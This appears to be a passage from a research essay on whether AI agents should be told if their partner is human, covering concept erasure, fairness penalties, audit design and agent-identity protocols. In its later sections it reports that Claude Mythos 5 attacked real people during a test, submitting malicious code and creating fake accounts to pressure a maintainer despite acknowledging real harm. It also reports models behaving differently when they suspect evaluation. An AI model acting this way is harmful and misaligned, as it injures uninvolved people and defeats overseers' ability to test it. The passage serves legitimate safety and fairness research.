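Rare words seem to explain part of the leak. The posts that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than the posts on which they disagreed, perhaps because those words appeared too few times in training for the network to learn to hide what they reveal. An agent might likewise learn to hide what its partners' common habits reveal but still react to unusual habits.

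### Newer ways to erase an attribute

Other methods erase an attribute from the internal states of a trained model. Linear methods find the directions in which the groups differ and remove them. Classifiers that can only draw a straight boundary between groups then can't detect the attribute, but a nonlinear classifier may still do so. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes protection against nonlinear classifiers as largely an open problem.

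Linear erasure can also reduce a model's accuracy. Orgad and Belinkov applied one such method to sentiment classification. In one model, it reduced the typical racial gap from 27.0 to 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 63.3%. In another, accuracy fell by 2.3 points, but the gap also shrank less, from 26.7 to 19.6 points.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier nonlinear methods also left attributes partly recoverable, even when they retrained the language model. Their method, Obliviator, looks for smooth functions of the internal state that correlate with the attribute and changes the state to reduce those correlations. In theory, if no function of the state correlates with any function of the attribute, the two are independent. Obliviator works in small steps because erasing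 the attribute all at once tends to destroy useful information too.

At every level of erasure, Obliviator preserved more useful information than the methods Akbari and colleagues compared it with. Erasing more of the attribute still meant losing some useful information, but the loss was smaller for more capable language models, whose internal states separate the attribute more cleanly from everything else.

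*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees of erasure. It argues that earlier methods leave it uncertain whether an attribute is gone or merely harder to recover. The guarantees depend on conditions on the whole population of texts, but an agent's mix of partners changes whenever developers release new models.

These methods typically erase an attribute from a single summary of a text. But a language-model agent has internal states for every word of a conversation. States that don't reveal the partner's type individually may reveal it in combination, as a reply's length and timing can.

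Perfect erasure would also cause a problem for reciprocity. Suppose again that humans defect by mistake in 10% of rounds and AIs in 2%, and that the agent reacts only to the last move. It cooperates with probability *q*₁ after a cooperative move and *q*₂ after a defection. Its cooperation gap is then

(0.98 *q*₁ + 0.02 *q*₂) − (0.90 *q*₁ + 0.10 *q*₂) = 0.08 (*q*₁ − *q*₂)

The gap is zero only if *q*₁ = *q*₂, which means the agent ignores what its partner did. An agent whose internal state contained nothing about the partner's type therefore could not play tit-for-tat, and partners who always defect could exploit it. A designer who thinks it is fair for the agent to respond to moves could instead train the adversary on pairs of games with identical moves. The agent would then learn to hide what style and timing reveal, but could still reciprocate.

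### Penalising the cooperation gap

A designer can also leave the agent's internal state alone and penalise the gap itself. The agent then trains to maximise

E[*R*] − λ |P(C | A) − P(C | H)|

where *R* is its reward. The designer needs the label to compute the second term, but the agent doesn't need it, either in training or in use.

To close the gap without the label, the agent may have to infer its partner's type. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, study the equivalent problem for predictions, such as forecasting a law student's grades without knowing the student's race. They minimise the prediction error plus λ times a measure of the difference between groups. With partner types in place of their groups, the best correction for each individual depends on

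Δ(*x*) = P(H | *x*) / P(H) − P(A | *x*) / P(A)

which is positive when the history *x* is more typical of humans. If half of all partners are human, a partner who makes three mistakes in 20 rounds is human with a probability of 97%, and Δ is 0.97/0.5 − 0.03/0.5 = 1.88. The penalty thus encourages the agent to recognise humans so that it can compensate them. If the designer later dropped the penalty and continued training, the agent could use the same skill to exploit them.

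The compensation also depends on how a partner behaves, so it can go to the wrong partners. An agent might equalise its rates by cooperating more with partners who make typing errors. This would benefit an AI that makes errors but not a human who types carefully.

The form of the penalty affects who benefits. Suppose an agent quotes delivery prices and charges humans 2 more than AIs for small orders and 6 more for large ones. One penalty that Generali Lince and colleagues analyse grows with the size of the difference. At moderate strength, it could halve both differences, to 1 and 3. Another penalty counts only whether the prices differ. It could equalise prices for small orders, which requires little change, and leave the difference of 6 on large ones.

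A penalty controls only the quantity the designer puts into it, so an agent can cooperate equally often with humans and AIs but still cooperate with humans mainly when little is at stake. The penalty above also doesn't distinguish between cooperating more with humans and cooperating less with AIs.

Labels may be unavailable if the designer trains the agent on logs of ordinary use. Orgad and Belinkov designed BLIND for this situation. It trains a second model to predict, from the main model's internal state, whether the main model will answer each training example correctly. If that is easy to predict, the main model is probably relying on a shortcut, so BLIND gives the example less weight. In the sentiment task, BLIND reduced the typical racial gap from 26.7 to 24.0 percentage points, while a version that used race labels reduced it to 12.4.

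### Training with the label and averaging over it

Including the label in training can remove some proxy effects that deleting it creates. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed training models that set prices or decide eligibility with the prohibited attribute included, so that its effect can be separated from those of other features. When the model is used, it averages its predictions across groups, weighted by each group's share of the population, instead of using the individual's own attribute. This can eliminate proxy effects while predicting more accurately than a model that bans every contentious feature.

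Suppose a delivery agent estimates the value of accepting an order. The true value starts at 3. It drops by 1 if the partner mistypes, because wrong addresses cause wasted trips, and by 2 if the partner is human, for some unrelated reason. Half of all partners are human, and 80% of humans mistype, compared with 5% of AIs.

| Training | Estimate if the partner mistypes | Estimate if not | Apparent cost of mistyping |
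|---|---|---|---|
| Without the label | 0.12 | 2.65 | 2.53 |
| With the label, then averaged | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Without the label, the agent overestimates the loss from mistyping because 94% of the partners who mistype are human. Averaging recovers the true loss of 1 and removes the extra 1.53, which arose because mistyping was a proxy for being human.

Averaging doesn't guarantee that humans and AIs are treated equally on average. Humans still get a lower estimate (1.2, compared with 1.95 for AIs) because they mistype more often. The figures would have been 0.62 and 2.53 without the label in training. Someone who thinks wasted trips are a fair reason for a lower estimate would accept the remaining difference.

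The method suits one-off predictions better than repeated games. In the earlier example, 40% of partners are humans who always cooperate, 60% are AIs that play tit-for-tat, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. With a label, the best policy is to defect against every human and cooperate with every AI. An agent that averaged these two policies would cooperate with every partner with probability 0.6 in each round. Its cooperation gap would be zero, but it would earn 19.4 on average, less than the 20 it could earn by always cooperating. A human partner would earn 4 and an AI partner 11.2, compared with the 20 each would earn from an agent that always cooperated.

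The agent would do better to average each move's estimated value over the two kinds of partner, using its 40% probability of a human and 60% probability of an AI, and then choose the move with the higher average. Cooperating in the first round is worth 38 with a human, whom the agent expects to exploit from the next round, and 20 with an AI. Defecting is worth 40 with a human and 18.4 with an AI. The averages are 27.2 for cooperating and 27.04 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. Because it never updates the two probabilities, the same calculation leads it to cooperate with everyone in every later round.

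This result is fragile. If more than 44% of partners were human, the agent would defect in the first round. Any AI partner would then retaliate, and the agent would have to estimate how a human who retaliates would play, although no human retaliated during its training. Averaging over the two types requires estimates for both after every history, including histories that only one type produces.

### Three ways to test conduct

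Conduct is harder to check than the inputs and the reward rule, and the available tests answer different questions.

| Test | What the auditor does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Matched swap | Changes the partner's style and timing but keeps the moves | Counterfactual equality, except for differences in moves |
| Free-running partners | Lets humans and AIs play complete games | Equal rates |
| Outside classifier | Tries to read the partner's type from the agent's internal state | Whether the agent has the information |

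For a matched swap, the auditor could take a recorded chat with a human, rewrite the messages and delays to resemble an AI's, and check whether the agent's probability of cooperating changes. If the agent receives only moves, there is nothing to swap and it passes automatically. An agent that stops cooperating for good after one defection would pass this way, even though its gap was 55 points in round 21 of the earlier example.

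Tests with free-running partners would detect that gap, because they let humans and AIs make their usual mistakes and respond to the agent in their own ways. But these tests don't show whether a gap arose because the agent recognised the humans or because it reciprocated by the same rule with everyone.

An outside classifier can find information about the partner's type that hasn't yet affected the agent's conduct. Elazar and Goldberg's results suggest that the auditor should train a new classifier after the agent's training ends, and test it on new partners. Even if that classifier can't identify the partner's type, a better one might.

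Even if a classifier can tell from an agent's internal state whether its partner is human, the agent may not use that information. Elazar and Goldberg examined DeepMoji, a network that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion posts to predict emoji. A classifier could correctly guess an author's race from the network's internal state 84.7% of the time, although DeepMoji wasn't trained to predict race. An auditor could test whether an agent uses such information by erasing it from the agent's internal state and checking whether the agent's conduct changes.

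### How many interactions an audit needs

Small gaps take many interactions to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number needed per type is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the rate of cooperation and *d* is the gap. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. When the agent cooperates about half the time, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,570 interactions with each type. A 10-point gap takes about 390, and a 1-point gap about 39,000.

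The formula assumes that interactions are independent, but rounds with the same partner are not. Suppose each partner plays 20 rounds and the correlation between the agent's moves towards the same partner is 0.3. The auditor then needs 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as many rounds, or about 10,500 per type, from roughly 530 humans and 530 AIs. By comparison, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recruited 698 people for their whole experiment.

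A small audit that finds no significant gap is weak evidence that conduct is equal. With 200 independent interactions per partner type, the margin of error on the gap is about 10 points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is smaller than 5 points, an auditor needs about 1,710 interactions per type, even if the true gap is zero.

### Auditing with inferred types

Auditors often don't know which partners are human, so they may use a classifier to guess. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that treating the inferred groups equally does not guarantee equal treatment of the true groups. Their counterexample applies directly to partners. Suppose half of all partners are human and every partner writes in one of three styles.

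| Style | Share of humans | Share of AIs | Classifier's guess | Agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 80% | 0% | Human | Half the time |
| Plain | 0% | 60% | AI | Always |
| Formal | 20% | 40% | AI | Never |

The classifier makes the best possible guess for each style and is right 90% of the time. The agent cooperates with half of the partners the classifier calls human, and also with half of those it calls AIs, since plain and formal writers are equally common overall. An audit based on these guesses would find no gap, even though the agent actually cooperates with 40% of humans and 60% of AIs.

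The classifier mislabels only humans who write formally, and the agent never cooperates with them. Besides knowing that a classifier is 90% accurate, the auditor therefore needs to know whether its errors are related to how the agent behaves. This requires a sample of partners whose true type is known.

Remedies that rely on inferred types have a similar problem. A rule that treats two groups equally when given their true labels can treat them unequally when given guesses. In Generali Lince and colleagues' experiments on real data, a correction based on guessed groups gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than their method, which uses the probability of belonging to each group.

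### Simulated people

The simulated people in training and testing would probably be language models told to act like human users, so the agent's "human" partners would also be AIs. An adversary or a gap penalty would remove differences in how the agent treats simulated people and other AIs, but these may not be the differences that matter with real people.

Current simulations can be told apart from the people they imitate, as GPT-5's imitations of users' messages showed, so an agent could pass every test with simulated people and still show a large gap in conduct with real ones. No published experiment appears to have tested this for cooperation, but an auditor could do so by keeping a group of real people out of training and using them only for the final test.

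An agent may also conclude that real people are simulated. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

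The supposed belief that nobody was real may therefore not explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. An agent trained mostly with simulated people would have more reason to assume that its next human partner was simulated too, and might cooperate less if it thought nobody would be harmed.

### Agents that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, though considering this does not necessarily change a model's behavior.

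Anthropic has estimated how often awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, as the blogger cheema describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Investigators examined the model's internal states in transcripts of automated audits, and another model judged whether this awareness had shaped a substantive choice. It judged that this had happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was, or whether it made behaviour better or worse.

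Test awareness could have anywhere from a negligible to a severe effect on an audit. Suppose an agent has a cooperation gap of 20 points in ordinary use but treats everyone equally whenever awareness of a test affects its choices. If that happens in 43% of interactions, the auditor will measure a gap of 11.4 points, which is easy to detect with 1,570 interactions with each type of partner. If it happens in 96%, the measured gap will be 0.8 points, and detecting it will take about 61,000 interactions with each type.

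Unequal treatment in a test is therefore stronger evidence than equal treatment. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated.

An agent has less reason to suspect a test during ordinary use, but records of that use rarely show whether each partner was human. An auditor could ask a random sample of partners to verify whether they are human, then compare the agent's conduct toward humans and AIs among those who agree. However, the partners who agree may not be typical of those the agent deals with.

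## What hiding the partner's type costs human partners

Hiding the partner's type from an agent is meant to protect humans, but it can also hurt them. An agent that can't tell humans from AIs can't make allowances for people who are slower or less reliable than a program, or show people any special restraint it has learned. The protection also may not last beyond training, because many of the systems agents use to deal with each other now identify them as AIs.

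### One rule for everyone

Suppose an agent negotiates by chat for 20 rounds and withdraws from any partner who misses two or more replies. Humans miss 10% of rounds, because they have meetings and flat batteries, while AIs miss 2%. The probability that a human misses at most one reply is

0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ = 0.39

and the same formula gives 0.94 for an AI. The agent therefore abandons about 61% of humans and 6% of AIs, although it has no label and applies one rule to everyone.

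Tit-for-tat also treats humans worse if they make more mistakes, but its retaliation gives the partner a reason not to defect again. A missed reply only makes the agent wait, and withdrawing won't make a partner who is in a meeting reply sooner.

American employment law has a test for neutral rules like this one. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes how the Duke Power Company began requiring a high-school diploma for promotion in 1955, which shut out many Black employees. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motive, because it had little to do with job performance. It would have been lawful if the work had required a diploma. By this standard, the agent's rule is acceptable only if missing two replies is a reliable sign of a bad partner.

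### What a missed reply means

How reliably missed rounds indicate a faulty partner depends on whether the partner is a human or an AI. Suppose that 5% of humans have lost interest, 5% of AIs have failing software, and these faulty partners miss 30% of rounds. The other humans miss 10% and the other AIs miss 2%, as before. The rule drops 99% of faulty partners of either type, but 47% of the AIs it drops are faulty, compared with only 8% of the humans.

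Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the same problem with COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 without regard to gender. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with that score more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and the two-point gap held across the whole range. A judge who detained everyone above a certain score would lock up some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

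They argue that excluding a protected attribute is harmless if the attribute doesn't help predict the outcome, but generally causes unjustified harm if it does. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason. The state's Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016 but did not rule on whether it violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

Their preferred policy is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, with protected attributes if necessary, and then apply one cut-off to everyone. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, their formula tells the agent to withdraw when

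P(faulty) ≥ *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

where *c*₁ is the cost of dropping a sound partner and *c*₂ is the cost of keeping a faulty one. If the two costs are equal, the cut-off is 50%. After 20 rounds, an agent that knows its partner's type should then drop AIs that have missed four or more replies, and humans who have missed six or more. It would lose only about 1% of sound humans.

An agent that doesn't know the type has to choose one number for everyone. The best choice depends on how common humans are.

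| Share of partners who are human | Missed replies at which a blind agent should withdraw | Sound humans it drops |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 1% |
| 10% | 5 | 4% |
| 1% | 4 | 13% |

When half its partners are human, a well-designed blind agent treats humans as an informed one would. Sound AIs almost never miss five replies, so a partner who has missed that many is probably human or faulty, and the agent can reasonably wait. Blindness then hurts the agent, which keeps some faulty AIs for too long. When humans are rare, the best single rule is the one that suits AIs, and humans are worse off under it. The two-miss rule is worse for humans than any of these rules, but a designer who tested only with AIs might still choose it, since it loses just 6% of them.

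The argument for using the partner's type is strongest when humans are a small minority of an agent's partners, and it also requires accurate records. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn of "label bias", which arises when the recorded outcome is a poor measure of the real one. For example, American police arrest Black people at higher rates than white people for the same minor offences, so a model that predicts arrests will exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose. Similarly, an agent that withdraws after two missed replies can't observe whether the partner would have come back. If it logs every such partner as faulty, it will learn from those records to treat humans as unreliable.

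A more serious problem is that the argument leaves out what the agent is predicting. An agent might estimate how likely its partner is to put up with exploitation, use the partner's type to improve the estimate, and apply the same cut-off to everybody. It would then exploit mostly humans. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and the usual example is a car insurer that charges men more because they have more accidents. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a single cut-off may not be suitable when a decision leaves others worse off. Defection is such a decision, because the agent gains and its partner loses. Knowing the type helps humans when the agent uses it to interpret their mistakes rather than to predict what they will tolerate.

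### Restraint that depends on seeing a human

Language models may also have learned to hold back when they know they are dealing with a person. The main evidence is an allocation experiment by Wang and colleagues, who ran 64 GPT-4o mini agents, each playing a school student. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others and received none itself. Option 7 was neutral. On the "equal-penalty" task, it gave each recipient 12 points, and each step down from 7 moved one point from the recipient in the other group to the recipient in the agent's own group.

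The other two tasks changed how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained. The table shows the average option agents chose when one recipient came from each group.

| Task | Other group made up of agents | Other group described as human |
|---|---|---|
| Double penalty | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal penalty | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half penalty | 2.84 | 6.95 |

On the equal-penalty task, an average of 4.17 means about 14.8 points for the agent's own side and 9.2 for the other. An average of 6.72 means 12.3 and 11.7, a split that did not differ significantly from how agents divided points between two members of the same group. Bias between groups of agents was largest on the half-penalty task, where favouring one's own side took the fewest points from the other, but agents showed no bias against humans on that task.

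Wang and colleagues attribute this to two tendencies. Agents favour their own group by default, and they follow a norm of restraint towards humans only when they believe a human is present. When the researchers led agents to believe that the supposed humans were not real, the bias returned.

Being unsure is different from holding a false belief that someone has implanted, and no condition in the experiment simply left the agents unsure. The closest was a safeguard that had agents record that they could not verify who the others were and would follow the task's labels. With the safeguard, the average on the equal-penalty task was 6.96. So admitting uncertainty need not revive the bias, at least when the agent still has a label to follow.

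An identity-blind agent would have no such label, so if Wang and colleagues are right about the norm, it might treat humans the way these agents treated the other group of agents. However, these agents could favour their own group only because the prompts included everyone's group. The printed prompts describe participants as students in a group, without saying that any of them are AIs. If a design removed the group labels along with the human label, the agent would have no group to favour unless it inferred one. The experiment does not show which effect would be stronger, and it tested only one small model that is no longer current.

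### Told that the target is real

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test. The model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The replay of the incident suggests that recognising a human does not always stop a model from attacking them.

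Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the moment just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary and continues from that. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, which said or implied that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, with a simulator answering its commands so that nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

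With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 trials.

An explicit rule about conduct therefore had far more effect than information about who the target was. The trials do not show whether the rule would have worked alone, because it was added to the 16 clarifications and repeated that the people were real.

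The result may differ from that of the allocation experiment because sparing the maintainer meant that Mythos 5 had to give up what it considered a promising route to finishing its task, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents lost nothing by dividing points fairly. If that is the explanation, a human label would protect people least when an agent has most to gain from treating them badly. But the two experiments differ in many other ways. For example, the replay concerns attacks in hacking challenges, with the usual cybersecurity filters switched off, rather than cooperation between partners.

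Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models, and six showed this mismatch between what they said and did. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test.

The replay also shows how badly a model can go wrong when it guesses who is human. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. It also inferred this from a profile that mentioned AI tools. Many human programmers use such tools, so neither fact distinguishes a human from an AI. All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them as its attack went on.

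This is a reason not to leave an agent to guess its partner's type. A human who drafts messages with an AI assistant may look like an AI, and an agent that would gain from that conclusion may accept it too readily. Supplying the correct information did not solve the problem either, since Mythos 5 had it and attacked anyway.

### Labels that return after training

A designer can control what an agent sees in training, but a deployed agent interacts with its partners through systems that other people built. Many of these systems now label AI agents as AI.

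*We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different developers work together. A server that hosts an agent publishes an "agent card" at a predictable web address. This machine-readable file lists the agent's skills, with descriptions and sample requests. A partner with such a card is almost certainly not a human typing. But the card does not prove which agent the partner is, because A2A makes authentication and digital signatures optional.

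Other schemes provide proof. In Web Bot Auth, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls an emerging protocol, an agent signs its requests to a website. The website checks the signature against a registered public key (*Proof-of-Agentness*, 2026). Payment companies have built similar systems. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, and OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for checkout by agents. A shop's own sales agent could easily receive this information along with the order.

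These schemes mark only AIs, so the lack of a mark is evidence that a partner is human. Suppose that half of an agent's partners are human and that 70% of AIs carry a mark. The probability that an unmarked partner is human is then 1/(1 + 0.3), or 77%. If 95% of AIs carry a mark, it is 95%. The cooperation gap on the first move, which is zero in an identity-blind design, could then be as large as 70 percentage points in the first case and 95 in the second.

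Logging in to an ordinary account would reveal little by comparison. *Proof-of-Agentness* notes that a program can use a person's valid login, and that a simple script can use an agent's verified identity. Some systems do try to certify humans. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) mentions CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and "proof-of-personhood" systems, which let people show they are human without giving up their privacy. If such systems became common, an agent would directly receive the label marking its partner as human.

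None of this follows from laws that require AIs to identify themselves to people. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, for instance, generally requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not require anyone to tell the AI that its partner is human. An agent that tells every partner it is an AI can satisfy such a rule without identifying which partners are human. The rule can still affect the agent's behaviour indirectly, because people play differently when they know they face an AI, and the agent can detect the difference.

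Many of the new credentials also connect an AI to a person. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user signs a mandate, which the agent presents to payment services as proof of human intent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls this protocol an exception among current approaches because it takes steps towards a chain of authority that anyone can trace back to a human. *AI Identity* (2026) describes proposed "dual-identity credentials", which bind an agent to the person or organisation that owns it.

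When a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, each agent's partner is an AI, but the person that partner represents bears the loss if the deal is bad. An agent that cooperated more with AIs would favour people who send an agent over people who negotiate for themselves. That would give everyone a reason to use an agent and put people who can't afford or don't trust one at a disadvantage.

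A designer can keep some of these labels away from the model. Separate software could verify the partner's signature and show the agent only that the partner has permission to trade. The list of skills on an agent card is harder to hide, because the agent may need to know what its partner can do. The designer could give human partners a card in the same format, but a skill such as translating 400 pages in a morning would still suggest that the partner is an AI.

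If an agent trained without the labels later receives them, equal treatment is no longer guaranteed, because a human and an AI can no longer produce identical histories. Nobody will have seen during training how the agent reacts to the labels, either. A language model's pretraining data probably includes descriptions of agent cards and payment mandates, so it may infer a partner's type the first time it encounters one.

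### The case for telling the agent

The alternative is to tell the agent its partner's type and require it to meet a standard of treatment. For example, it might have to drop no more than 2% of sound partners of either type, or never exploit a partner who has cooperated throughout. A designer could train the agent to meet this standard with a penalty like the one on the cooperation gap.

The best argument for telling agents their partner's type is that fair treatment sometimes requires different rules. For example, an agent might wait for six missed replies from a human but four from an AI because those counts indicate the same probability that the partner is faulty. A blind agent can treat humans as well as this one does only if enough of its partners are human. Telling agents the type also lets designers give them duties owed only to humans, such as allowing a person time to sleep before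 a deadline expires.

Giving the agent a verified partner type also makes auditing easier. An auditor who doesn't know which partners were human has to guess, and even a classifier that is right 90% of the time can hide a gap of 20 percentage points between human and AI partners. If the agent receives a verified type, its logs can record it, and the auditor can count the cases for each type. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for safety reasons. They would keep identity in a protected field that the system checks at the start of each interaction, so that an agent's restraint does not depend on what it has come to believe about its partner.

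People who favor telling the agent its partner's type can also argue that withholding it often hides very little. In the earlier example, where humans always cooperate and AIs play tit-for-tat, each human ended up with −16.4 points when the agent had to probe its partners, compared with −20 when it knew their type from the start.

### The case for keeping the agent blind

If the AIs in that example, still 60% of partners, play grim trigger instead, a blind agent does best by cooperating with everyone, as long as no other cue distinguishes the two types. Every human then earns 20 points. An agent that sees the label can exploit the humans for 40 points each instead of 20 and still cooperate with the AIs. Each human then ends with −20, which is 40 points less than without the label.

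A standard of treatment needs a penalty large enough to outweigh the temptation to exploit humans. The agent gains 20 points for each human it exploits, so the penalty must exceed 20 points if the designer detects every violation, and 200 if the designer detects one in ten. Blindness needs no enforcement in this population, because a blind agent has nothing to gain by breaking the rule. A written standard would also require the designer to foresee every form of bad treatment, which blindness does not.

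A label can also lead an agent to ignore better evidence about its partner. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could deny loans to creditworthy people from minorities by judging applicants only by neighbourhood and ignoring income and credit history. The bank's risk scores would pass a common statistical test for fairness as long as people of different races in the same neighbourhood defaulted at similar rates. Similarly, an agent that knows its partner is human might assume the partner is unreliable despite a record of 20 prompt replies. If the label is hidden, the agent has to rely on that record.

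Different rules for humans and AIs also give partners a reason to lie about their type, which a single rule would avoid. If humans may miss six replies and AIs only four, a faulty AI gains by claiming to be human. The agent then needs reliable proof of personhood, which honest people have to provide before they can order a delivery. If the agent treats AIs better, people gain by posing as AIs.

In the replay of the Mythos 5 incident, the model still attacked in 12% of trials after reading in a summary that it must not. This gives little reason to trust a standard that exists only as an instruction. Training against bad treatment might work better, but the replay did not test that.

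A designer could also give the label to only part of the system. A separate timer could use it to set the deadlines, while the model that decides whether to cooperate receives only whether the partner met them. Humans would get the extra time they need, and the model would have no direct label to exploit. The model could still get some information about the partner's type from the deadlines, since a partner who takes three hours to reply and is not marked late is probably human.
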